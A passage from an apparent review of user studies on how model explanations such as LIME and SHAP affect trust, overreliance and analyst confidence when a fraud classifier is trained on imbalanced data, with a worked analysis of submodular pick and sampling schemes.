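Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model. The researchers stress this result, which is serious for anyone who relies on explanations to catch faults. But people who saw explanations gave the flawed model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations also rated the flawed model below the sound one. Those who saw influence functions gave both models a 3, which suggests that they were cautious in general and had not detected the flaw.

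In this experiment, explanations reduced misplaced trust but did not eliminate it, which counts against the idea that adding explanations always makes people overtrust a bad model. The result applies to fraud only indirectly, because the experiment used images and did not include LIME or SHAP. The model it tested also had a different flaw from the bank's bad model, which ignores the right signal instead of relying on the wrong one.

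The warning helped only those who used TCAV, whose median rating of the flawed model was 2. TCAV requires users to name the concept they want to test, so it works only if they already suspect a problem.

Explanations can also raise false alarms. The image methods often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a user who noticed the highlight could reject a sound model.

### Accurate details that leave out the flaw

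The experiment closest to the bank's situation used a model that was accurate only because one outcome was rare. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built the model from records of about 20,000 American law graduates who had taken the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass.

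The model's accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would get by predicting a pass for everyone. Its wrong predictions of failure therefore outnumber its correct ones by 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people in 20,000. Participants did not see the 94.8% figure, without which 93.7% sounds impressive.

Correll and colleagues divided 83 people into three groups. Each person read eight candidate profiles with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. The first group also learned who had developed the model. The second group received the same information plus performance statistics, including accuracy. The third group received all of this plus charts of each candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

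All this information was correct, but it did not help anyone judge whether the model was fair. For the similar candidates, the researchers deliberately showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to see that the model would fail every Black man.

The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of profiles, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. It was also more likely to follow the model when the model was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%). Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. The second group scored 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

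Participants with more information were also less suspicious of the model. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none fully did. People with more information rated the model as fairer on race, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly on gender, overall bias or ethics.

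This is good evidence that accurate information about individual cases can increase both trust and overreliance when it omits something important. The €38 supermarket explanation has a similar omission.

But this experiment did not use local explanations like those LIME or SHAP produces. Because the model uses only race and sex, SHAP would have given every other feature a contribution of exactly zero. A reader could have seen the problem in the explanation for a single profile, even that of a candidate who passed. Correll and colleagues had to withhold this information to hide the flaw, which the bank would not need to do.

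The experiment also did not vary how the eight profiles were selected. With a failure rate of 5.2%, about 65% of random samples of eight would contain nobody who had failed. Comparing such samples with ones that included several failures would have shown whether the choice of cases changes the effect.

### A tool that suggests dengue too often

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compared a model trained on balanced data with one trained on imbalanced data. In the experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom used a screening tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers generated the patients' symptoms from descriptions on medical websites.

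The balanced model's training data had equal numbers of dengue, cold and influenza cases. For the unbalanced model, the researchers removed most of the cold and influenza cases, so dengue made up about 90% of the training data. The unbalanced model scored 95.0% on its training data, but only 73.2% on test data with similar numbers of each disease. The balanced model scored 81.9% on the same test data.

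Before they started, participants read that colds are the most common human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They judged 60 patients with each model. For each patient, they chose a disease, saw the model's diagnosis, and could change their answer. The researchers picked the cases so that each model got 30 of its 60 diagnoses wrong, but the two models differed in their pattern of errors.

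The table's first two rows show how often people responded well when they disagreed with the model. The last two follow from the paper's regression, which controls for how many patients a participant had already judged.

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |
| Dengue answers for each common-cold answer, before advice | 0.63 | 0.70 |
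| Dengue answers for each common-cold answer, after advice | 0.50 | 1.10 |

With the unbalanced model, people showed underreliance, rejecting most of the advice that would have corrected them. Of the 46 participants, 39 fell into a group that relied mainly on their own judgment, compared with 7 for the balanced model. Yet their answers also moved towards the disease the unbalanced model favoured. Its advice raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 58%, while the balanced model's advice lowered them by 21%. The often-quoted doubling of the odds is the ratio between these two effects (1.58 to 0.79).

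Participants could underrely on the unbalanced model and still adopt its bias because they did not reject all its advice equally. With that model, they abandoned a correct answer in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, but took correct advice in only 12% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. With the balanced model, the figures were 42% and 55%. In these disagreements, they followed the unbalanced model less often overall, but were more likely to switch to a wrong answer when they did.

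Some of the shift towards dengue does not show up in either reliance measure. If a participant first mistakes a cold for influenza and then switches to the model's wrong answer of dengue, she has adopted the model's bias. But because her first answer and the advice were both wrong, the case counts as neither correct self-reliance nor overreliance.

The bias also appeared in the answers people gave before seeing the model's advice. As they worked through the cases, people using the unbalanced model became more likely to choose dengue, while those using the balanced model became less likely to. Von Felten and colleagues think the model's bias and the human tendency to neglect base rates reinforced each other. But the unbalanced condition also included more dengue cases, so the symptoms people read may explain some of the change.

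They suggest that participants rejected the advice because they noticed its systematic bias. That is plausible, but part of the result could have a simpler explanation, which is that participants had just read that dengue was very rare and the tool kept suggesting it. Dengue was common in the experiment, so some of those suggestions were correct, but anyone who applied the stated base rates would have rejected them.

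The screening tool looked odd because it predicted a rare disease far too often. The bank's model instead predicts fraud too rarely, passing 99.9% of payments when 99.8% are legitimate. Its output therefore fits the common knowledge that fraud is rare.

The experiment does not test whether sensible-looking explanations make users overtrust a model trained on imbalanced data. Half of the diagnoses its participants saw were wrong, while a small random sample of payments usually contains no errors. The outcome that was common in the training data was rare in the world, whereas fraud is rare in both. The tool also gave its diagnoses without reasons. Von Felten and colleagues describe no explanations in their procedure, and discuss them only as something to combine with balanced data in future.

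It does show that imbalanced training data can affect users through the pattern of a model's errors, even when its visible accuracy stays the same. Von Felten and colleagues also suggest that imbalance may influence people more than explanations do, but this is only a hypothesis because it rests on a comparison with an earlier study that used a different task.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment on a model trained on imbalanced data appears to make both comparisons needed to test for the illusion. The first compares showing users explanations with showing them none. The second compares showing them a random sample of cases with showing them a sample that deliberately includes the minority class.

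Adebayo et al. and Correll et al. each included a group that saw only predictions and basic information, but neither study varied how it sampled cases. Ribeiro et al. compared random pick with submodular pick, but every group saw explanations, and the flaw in the newsgroup classifier they used was common across cases.

The two experiments' opposite results make the combined experiment more important. Explanations lowered ratings of the flawed dog-breed classifier, while extra details raised trust in the bar exam model, possibly because the explanations gave people some way to see the flaw and the extra details did not. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and types of information, so comparing them cannot show whether that is the reason.

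A direct test could use the bank's model and four groups of users. Two groups would see 20 random payments, and the other two would see 20 payments that included ten known frauds. In each pair, only one group would see explanations. Everyone would learn the true outcomes, so nobody could mistake a missed fraud for a correct pass. If the illusion is real, explanations should raise users' estimates of the model's recall when the payments are random, and raise them less, or lower them, when the sample includes the known frauds.

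The second result is hard to predict. With 30% recall, the model would miss about seven of the ten frauds, which should shock most people with or without explanations. But an explanation that lists a familiar shop and a usual amount might make a miss look excusable, as the fretboard did for the misidentified guitar. In that case, explanations would raise trust in the model for both samples, and showing users known frauds would only partly correct the overtrust.

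The experiments above measured general trust, willingness to deploy a model or reliance on single predictions, but none had participants estimate a model's recall.

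## What explanations do to the accuracy and confidence of fraud analysts

Fraud analysts judge payments one at a time, so experiments with them measure whether explanations improve individual decisions and how confident participants are in those decisions, which is different from how much they trust the model. Employees of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, wrote or co-wrote the papers on all three main experiments. The results are mostly unfavourable to explanations, so a commercial interest in promoting explanations is unlikely to have produced them.

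### Experts who accepted conflicting explanations

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* presents two dashboards that explain a fraud model's predictions at Achmea, a Dutch insurer that employed one of the paper's three authors. The model consisted of 100 random forests of 500 decision trees each. Achmea had trained it on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, of which 129 were labeled as fraud. The company estimated that as many as 5% of its policies were fraudulent. If that rate held for this dataset, it contained up to 2,000 frauds, and the labels covered as few as 6% of them.

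For each prediction, the dashboards listed the features' contributions, showed how the score would change as a single feature varied, and gave short rules extracted from the forests. These three explanation methods picked out different features as important. They measure different things, so the disagreement does not prove any of them wrong, but a careful reader might have asked which one to believe.

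Five fraud experts and several data science teams accepted whatever explanation they saw, even when the researchers tried to raise doubts. The explanations show only which patterns the model uses, but the fraud experts also took them to show what causes fraud.

This was a case study without a comparison group or a measure of trust, and the paper does not say how the researchers chose the policies the experts looked at. The study shows that experienced people can accept conflicting explanations, but not how often they do or whether doing so changes their decisions.

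### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations help with real decisions. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments to an online retailer. They saw only the payment data for 200 payments, the data and the model's fraud score for another 200, and the data, score and an explanation for the other 900. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through a model's decision trees and credits each feature with the changes it makes to the prediction. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

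All the payments had scores in the range where the model was too uncertain for an automatic decision, and the researchers resampled them so that half were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer. They drew on the same set of payments but reassigned them so that analysts saw only payments they had not seen before. They kept fraud at 15%, its actual rate in the review band, and used 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new conditions showed useless explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

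| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Recall, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Recall, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 83.2% | 38.7% |
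| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 29.9% |

In the first experiment, analysts were less accurate when they saw the score, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of that loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

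Part of the contrast comes from the share of fraud. The analysts labelled most payments legitimate, as they would at work, which lowers accuracy far more when half the payments are fraudulent. If the first experiment had contained 15% fraud, and recall and the rate of false alarms had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy with explanations would then have been slightly higher than with data alone, instead of slightly lower.

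Even at 15% fraud, accuracy is a poor guide. A rule that approved every payment in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure of lost revenue, percent dollar regret. With the values they chose, it is

PDR = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate payments + 3 × value of missed frauds) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

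The 4 is made up of 1 for the legitimate sale itself and 3 for the customer's future purchases. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a legitimate payment of the same amount. If frauds and legitimate payments had the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue. The analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone, 9.0% with random features, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The difference between the score alone and these three methods was not statistically significant.

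Explanations also increased the average decision time. The score had cut it from 79 seconds to 51, mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments, and each escalation counted as an extra ten minutes. With the three real explanation methods, the average rose to between 58 and 67 seconds. In the 2024 conference version, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful for this task.

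For missed fraud, that conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because there were too few frauds to rule out serious harm. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with the real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop amounts to roughly eight more missed frauds. For LIME, a 95% confidence interval for the change in the share caught runs from a loss of 26 percentage points to a gain of 5.

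### Confidence in sensible and senseless explanations

After each decision in the second experiment, the analysts rated how confident they were. They gave the top rating to 12% of decisions with data only and 24% with the model score added. When they also had an explanation, the share was 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. The increases over the score alone were statistically significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. Lost revenue was also highest with LIME, although that difference could be due to chance.

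With the useless explanations, analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They also rated the quality of their information lower than when they had no explanation, even though they had the same data and score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one. The content of the explanations, rather than their mere presence, raised the analysts' confidence.

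This is some of the best evidence that plausible explanations make professionals more confident without making them more accurate. However, the analysts worked with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, and their confidence tended to rise along the way. Practice might account for some of that increase, and for the difference between SHAP, which came first among the explanations, and the others. But confidence fell with the useless explanations, which came last, when practice should have made the analysts most confident.

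However, the analysts' behaviour did not follow their ratings. If explanations had made them surer in a way that affected their decisions, they should have escalated fewer payments. They escalated 2.2% of payments with the score alone, between 2.6% and 3.2% with real explanations, and 1.2% with random features. A higher questionnaire rating may therefore be a poor predictor of whether an analyst will stop checking.

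In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that nonsensical explanations were easy to ignore, and that ignoring them made reviews faster. Another checked explanations against the data but expected to do so less as their trust grew. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments. Only three analysts were available for the experiment, too few to establish which of these habits is typical.

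In the first experiment, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common one appeared in 45.3%. The analysts were least likely to agree that LIME helped them decide faster, and Jesus and colleagues suspect that its repetitiveness was the reason. A manager who reads explanations of 20 ordinary payments may also see much the same list each time, which might bore her or convince her that the model is consistent.

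### Eight versions of SHAP

In the largest and most recent experiment involving fraud analysts, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, about 100 each. Only five of them were professional fraud analysts, though 25 already knew about Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets, which covered health risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud.

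For each case, participants saw the model's score, how that score compared with others, and the feature values. They usually also saw an explanation, which was a chart of the four largest SHAP contributions with a short sentence about each, but a comparison condition left this out. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation, if they had one, was clear or confusing.

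The researchers balanced the cases across the score thresholds at which a company would act, so the cases did not resemble random traffic. The fraud dataset had already been downsampled, leaving about one fraud in 11 payments. In the other four datasets, the outcome counted as a risk made up between 27% and 63% of cases.

The eight versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in some features when measuring the contribution of the others. The odds ratios in the table compare each version with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and with the average explanation for clarity. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

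| Version | Source of the filled-in values | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| Mean baseline | Each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Uniform | Any value in a set range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| Marginal | A random real case | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Joint-marginal | A different random case for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
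| Conditional | Similar real cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Counterfactual | Altered copies with a chosen outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Filtered conditional | Real cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

None of the eight explanation versions reliably changed accuracy. The mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions clearly raised confidence. The result for the filtered conditional version was borderline and, unlike the other three, would not remain significant after correcting for testing eight versions at once. If people had rated their confidence as strong in 30% of decisions without explanations, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 40%.

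The paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is stronger than these figures support. All eight estimates are above 1, but the one for the uniform version is only barely above it. The estimates are also not independent, because every version is compared with the same reviews without explanations. If confidence in those reviews happened to be low, all eight estimates would be too high. The paper's conclusion, that several versions significantly raised confidence, is more accurate.

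The difference matters for the bank because the marginal version is the usual form of SHAP and produced the supermarket explanation. Its odds ratio for confidence is 1.11, which would raise the 30% to only 32% and could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think ordinary SHAP charts make people much surer of their decisions, although its interval does not rule out a moderate effect.

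The accuracy results are imprecise too. The marginal version's odds ratio of 0.76 has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1.09. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, that interval would put their accuracy with explanations between 61% and 77%. The experiment clearly found no improvement in decisions across the eight versions taken together, but it cannot rule out a worthwhile gain or loss from any one of them.

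Clearer explanations did not always make people more confident. People found joint-marginal explanations the clearest, but these did not significantly raise their confidence. They found filtered conditional explanations confusing and, if anything, became more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend the conditional version for its clarity but warn that it inflates confidence. A bank that chose its charts by asking analysts which were clear could therefore end up with charts that inflate confidence or charts that don't.

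The analysis also controlled for how far the model's score was from the truth, and here the gap between confidence and accuracy is sharper. For the same increase in the model's error, people's odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, while their odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. People made many more mistakes when the model was wrong and hardly noticed. Some of those cases may have misled both people and the model, so this doesn't prove that people followed the model. The figures also combine reviews with and without explanations.

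The researchers call the rise in confidence a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Their figures do not measure deference directly, because an analyst who feels surer of a decision may be accepting the model's advice or rejecting it. They have published the individual reviews, so others can check whether explanations raised confidence as much for wrong decisions as for right ones.

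The published effects also combine all five datasets. Professional analysts were about as accurate and confident as other participants, but the results do not show whether explanations affected them differently. The earlier experiment with three analysts is therefore still the more direct evidence about fraud professionals.

### Following a wrong recommendation

Experiments on loans and hiring measured how often people accept wrong advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their own online studies, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job candidates. Participants saw the system's recommendation, its stated confidence, and either a local explanation or a description of the model's general rules or behaviour.

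When the recommendation was right, local explanations helped people more. The paper's regression implies that they raised the share of correct decisions from about 49% to 59% when the system's stated confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high. The stated confidence therefore mattered more than the type of explanation.

When the recommendation was wrong and the system had low confidence, the effect of local explanations depended on participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. According to the paper, explanations reduced how often low scorers copied the wrong answer from 28% to 11%, but increased it from 17% to 24% among high scorers. Cau and Spano suggest that people who think harder about an explanation may talk themselves into accepting a wrong answer.

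That would be a problem for a bank that relies on careful reviewers, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 133 decisions, and only the difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also do not match the paper's regression table, which implies copying rates between 62% and 81% in the hiring task. The effect has the same direction in both, but its size is unclear.

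The reanalysis included only people who saw one of these two kinds of explanation, so it cannot show whether local explanations cause overreliance. In the loan task, people also saw far more model errors than they would in normal use, as in the dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues. The researchers picked eight applications so that the model was wrong on half of them, although it was right on 83% of its test data.

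Written reasons can accompany wrong advice as easily as charts can. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language model investigate doubtful payments. It could look up the payment's details, the fraud classifier's score with its five largest SHAP contributions, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the most similar known cases. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale.

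The payments came from a simulated mobile-money dataset in which 0.13% of payments are fraudulent. Sharma selected 60 with intermediate scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent judged 39 correctly, compared with 43 for the classifier alone. It disagreed with the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of those cases.

In all eight disagreements, the classifier indicated fraud and the agent cleared the payment. The agent removed two false alarms but missed six frauds that the classifier had caught, a fifth of the frauds in the sample. One of the six was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 that the classifier had given a 67.7% probability of fraud. The agent noted that the receiving account had collected money from nine different senders, which could be suspicious, but cleared the payment because it was more similar to the nearest legitimate example than to the nearest fraudulent one.

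Class imbalance can make this reasonable-sounding argument misleading. The dataset has about 770 legitimate payments for every fraud. If the pools of examples were similarly uneven, the closest match to almost any payment would be legitimate because there would be so many more legitimate examples. A reader of the rationale would have to know the sizes of the two pools to spot the problem.

Sharma writes that the coherent rationales were a source of misplaced confidence, but this is an interpretation, because the study had no human reviewers and did not measure confidence. The agent could escalate cases but did not escalate any of the 60. The comparison is also small. If the agent's changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The agent also used an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a newer one might do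 better. The firmer result is that the agent's good and bad changes could not be told apart by how well it argued for them.

### From alerts to the whole model

At the online retailer, the model approved 82.1% of payments automatically and declined another 3.2%. The three analysts worked mainly on the payments in between, so their recall doesn't measure how much fraud the model approved without review.

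Testing analysts on doubtful payments may also understate how convincing explanations can be. An intermediate score often means that some features point towards fraud and others away from it, which gives the analyst a reason to look further. On the supermarket payment, nearly all the features point the same way. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that people were much more confident when the model was more certain, so a manager reading ordinary payments would probably start out more confident than these analysts, but it is unknown whether explanations would increase her confidence further.

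Greater confidence in single decisions could still affect how a bank judges its model if managers ask analysts what they think of the explanations. In the second experiment at the retailer, analysts rated their information as high quality in 68% of decisions with LIME, compared with 54% with the score alone, and they were most often sure of their decisions with LIME. Yet they caught 39% of the frauds they reviewed with LIME and 49% without it. A manager who saw only the ratings could conclude that LIME had improved the system, although the experiment gave no evidence of this.

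## Choosing which predictions to show

A bank has little control over how people react to explanations, but it can choose which payments they see without changing the model or the explanation method. It has to decide what the cases are for, because a set that shows the variety of reasons behind a model's predictions can give a poor idea of how much fraud the model misses.

### Submodular pick, step by step

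Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed together with LIME, starts from a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to read. It fills the budget in four steps:

1. Explain every case with LIME and record the results in a matrix W, with one row per case and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign.
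2. Give each feature an importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ). At equal weights, a feature that appears in many explanations scores higher than one that appears in few.
3. Define the coverage of a set of cases V as the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations: c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V]. The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
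4. Start with an empty set and keep adding whichever case increases coverage most, until the set has B cases.

Here is the matrix for five constructed payments:

| | Familiar shop | Usual amount | Home country | Late hour | New phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1, legitimate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment 2, legitimate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment 3, missed fraud | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
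| Payment 4, legitimate | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Payment 5, caught fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Importance | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Payment 1 has the highest coverage, 2.86, so the procedure picks it first. Payment 5 would then add 1.48 and payment 4 would add 0.71. Payments 2 and 3 would add nothing, because payment 1 already covers their features. The procedure therefore picks payment 5 next, and the two payments together cover all five features.

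Step 4 needs a shortcut because there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 cases from 10,000. Adding the best case each time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage. This holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that a case never adds more coverage to a set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. But the guarantee applies only to coverage of features. No step uses the true outcomes, so the method treats payment 3, a missed fraud, as a near-duplicate of payment 1.

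### The 2016 tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on their two newsgroup classifiers, one that relied on words from message headers and one trained without many of those words. They showed crowd workers both classifiers' explanations for six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or a simpler greedy method, and the documents were chosen by random pick or submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers.

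All four did well, but submodular pick did much better than random pick, and LIME did better than the greedy method with both ways of choosing documents. *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides by Singh, one of LIME's authors, reports that 89% of workers chose correctly with LIME and submodular pick, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 workers, the 95% interval is about 81% to 94%.

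The workers compared two classifiers but did not say how much they trusted either one. The better classifier was right on only 69.0% of the new web pages. A worker could correctly prefer it and still believe it was right on nearly all of them.

Submodular pick also did well in a simulation, for which Ribeiro and colleagues trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was nearly identical on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature in the explanations it saw, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that relied on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick did best, and its lead over random pick was largest when the user saw only a few cases. A real reader would find this harder than the simulated user, which recognised every misleading feature on sight.

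Crowd workers also tried to repair the worse newsgroup classifier by marking words to delete. Over three rounds, they removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. The classifiers repaired with submodular pick were more accurate on the new web pages.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) reports a similar benefit in simulations with data on income and hospital readmission. Submodular pick greatly increased coverage, here the share of new cases to which a user could apply the explanations, at the same level of precision. That is useful for learning about typical cases. But at the bank, a set of explanations that applied to every legitimate payment and no frauds would still have 99.8% coverage.

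The flaws that Ribeiro and colleagues tested for were all common in the data, which suited a procedure that favours common features. In these tests, the researchers neither varied class imbalance nor asked users how often a model misses a rare outcome.

### Submodular pick when fraud is rare

The formulas let us work out what the procedure would do with rare fraud. Suppose LIME explains 10,000 payments and lists six reasons for each. Three reasons appear in every explanation, and 30 others each appear in about a tenth of them. Another appears only when the model catches a fraud, which happens 20 times.

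| Reason | Explanations that list it | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three most common | 10,000 | 0.5 | 70.7 |
| Each of the 30 less common | 1,000 | 0.2 | 14.1 |
| The fraud reason | 20 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The fraud reason has the largest weight but the lowest importance, because it appears in so few explanations. Each of the most common reasons is 17 times as important as the fraud reason, and would be 278 times as important without the square root.

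The explanation for an ordinary payment lists the three most common reasons and three of the 30 others. The explanation for a caught fraud lists the three most common, two of the 30, and the fraud reason. After the first pick, an ordinary payment can add at most 42.4 to coverage, and a caught fraud at most 32.5. The procedure therefore picks ordinary payments until it has covered all 30 less common reasons, which takes about ten picks. A caught fraud comes eleventh, so a reader shown only six or ten predictions would not see it.

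The eleventh pick covers the last reason, so the procedure has no basis for choosing which cases fill the remaining nine places. A second caught fraud would add no new reason, and neither would a missed fraud with ordinary reasons, like the one at the supermarket.

With a budget of 20, submodular pick is much better than random pick at showing a caught fraud, which a random sample would include only 3.9% of the time. But this could make overtrust worse, because the reader sees one fraud, caught for a good reason, and very probably no missed fraud. The selection would also look the same at 30% recall as at 90%. In 10,000 of the bank's payments, the model would catch about six frauds at 30% recall and 18 at 90%. The fraud reason's importance would be 2.3 at 30% recall and 4.0 at 90%, but submodular pick would choose a caught fraud eleventh in both cases.

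Missed frauds with unusual explanations are an exception. If a suspicious reason almost made the model predict fraud, and no ordinary payment's explanation listed that reason, the procedure could pick the missed fraud to cover it.

Coverage counts any nonzero weight, and SHAP usually gives every feature some contribution, even if it is only −0.004. If the bank used full SHAP explanations, the first payment chosen would cover every feature and the other 19 choices would be arbitrary. To avoid this, the bank would have to cut each explanation to its largest contributions before choosing. It should also treat "new phone" and "no new phone" as separate reasons. Otherwise, an ordinary payment that lists the absence of a new phone would cover both.

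Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. At three seconds each, explaining 100,000 payments would take about 83 hours. If the bank saved time by explaining a random 1,000 payments and choosing among those, the sample would have a 55% chance of containing no caught fraud.

### Choosing by outcome, error or score

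A bank that knows which payments were fraudulent can make sure the selection includes frauds. It could stratify by true class, for example by randomly drawing ten known frauds and ten legitimate payments. It could also draw five payments from each cell of the confusion matrix (caught frauds, missed frauds, false alarms and correct passes). The table gives the average number of frauds a reader would see among 20 cases.

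| Selection | Needs true outcomes | Frauds shown at 30% recall | Frauds shown at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | No | 0.012 caught, 0.028 missed | 0.036 caught, 0.004 missed |
| Submodular pick, in the example above | No | 1 caught, almost 0 missed | 1 caught, almost 0 missed |
| Ten known frauds, ten legitimate payments | Yes | 3 caught, 7 missed | 9 caught, 1 missed |
| Five from each cell | Yes | 5 caught, 5 missed | 5 caught, 5 missed |

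If the bank shows users five cases from each cell of the confusion matrix, they see as many missed frauds as caught ones, so recall looks like 50% however well the model performs. Chromik and colleagues used a selection like this, which is useful for comparing the explanations of right and wrong predictions. To convey recall, the bank has to draw at random from all known frauds, without fixing how many of them the model caught.

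Stratifying by true class does not show precision, however. Only 40 of the 99,800 legitimate payments are false alarms, so a random sample of ten legitimate payments includes a false alarm only 0.4% of the time. The bank would have to sample from the flagged payments to show how often its flags are wrong.

Choosing predictions by score doesn't require knowing which payments were fraudulent. Suppose the 1,000 passed payments nearest the model's threshold contain 50 of the bank's 140 missed frauds. A random sample of 20 of these payments would then include one missed fraud on average. Scores can concentrate fraud at least this much, as in the online retailer's review band, where 15% of payments were fraudulent. But users still wouldn't see the supermarket fraud, which scored −7.8, or any other fraud that the model passed with confidence.

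If the bank selects errors to show, it should show their explanations too. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing the data's serious problems. A reader needs explanations to find out why the model missed certain frauds, though not to count them.

The bank can also print recall and precision next to the cases, though it needs the same outcomes to calculate them. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that a performance figure can override an impression based on agreement with the model, but the effect may not last. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites research in which a model's stated accuracy affected trust but quickly lost its influence once people had seen the model in practice. At the bank, people will mostly see a long run of correct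 passes, so the recall figure may have to stay on the screen.

For models that predict a rare outcome, the case for all these selections still rests mainly on arithmetic.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Mozannar and colleagues choose examples to teach people when to rely on a model. The learner answers a question with the model's help and then finds out whether she and the model were right. She also sees what similar cases have in common and writes down whether to trust the model on cases of that kind. The researchers assume that she will apply this lesson to any new case similar enough, and otherwise go by what she believed before. Their algorithm adds one example at a time, choosing the one whose lesson would most reduce the errors that she and the model make together.

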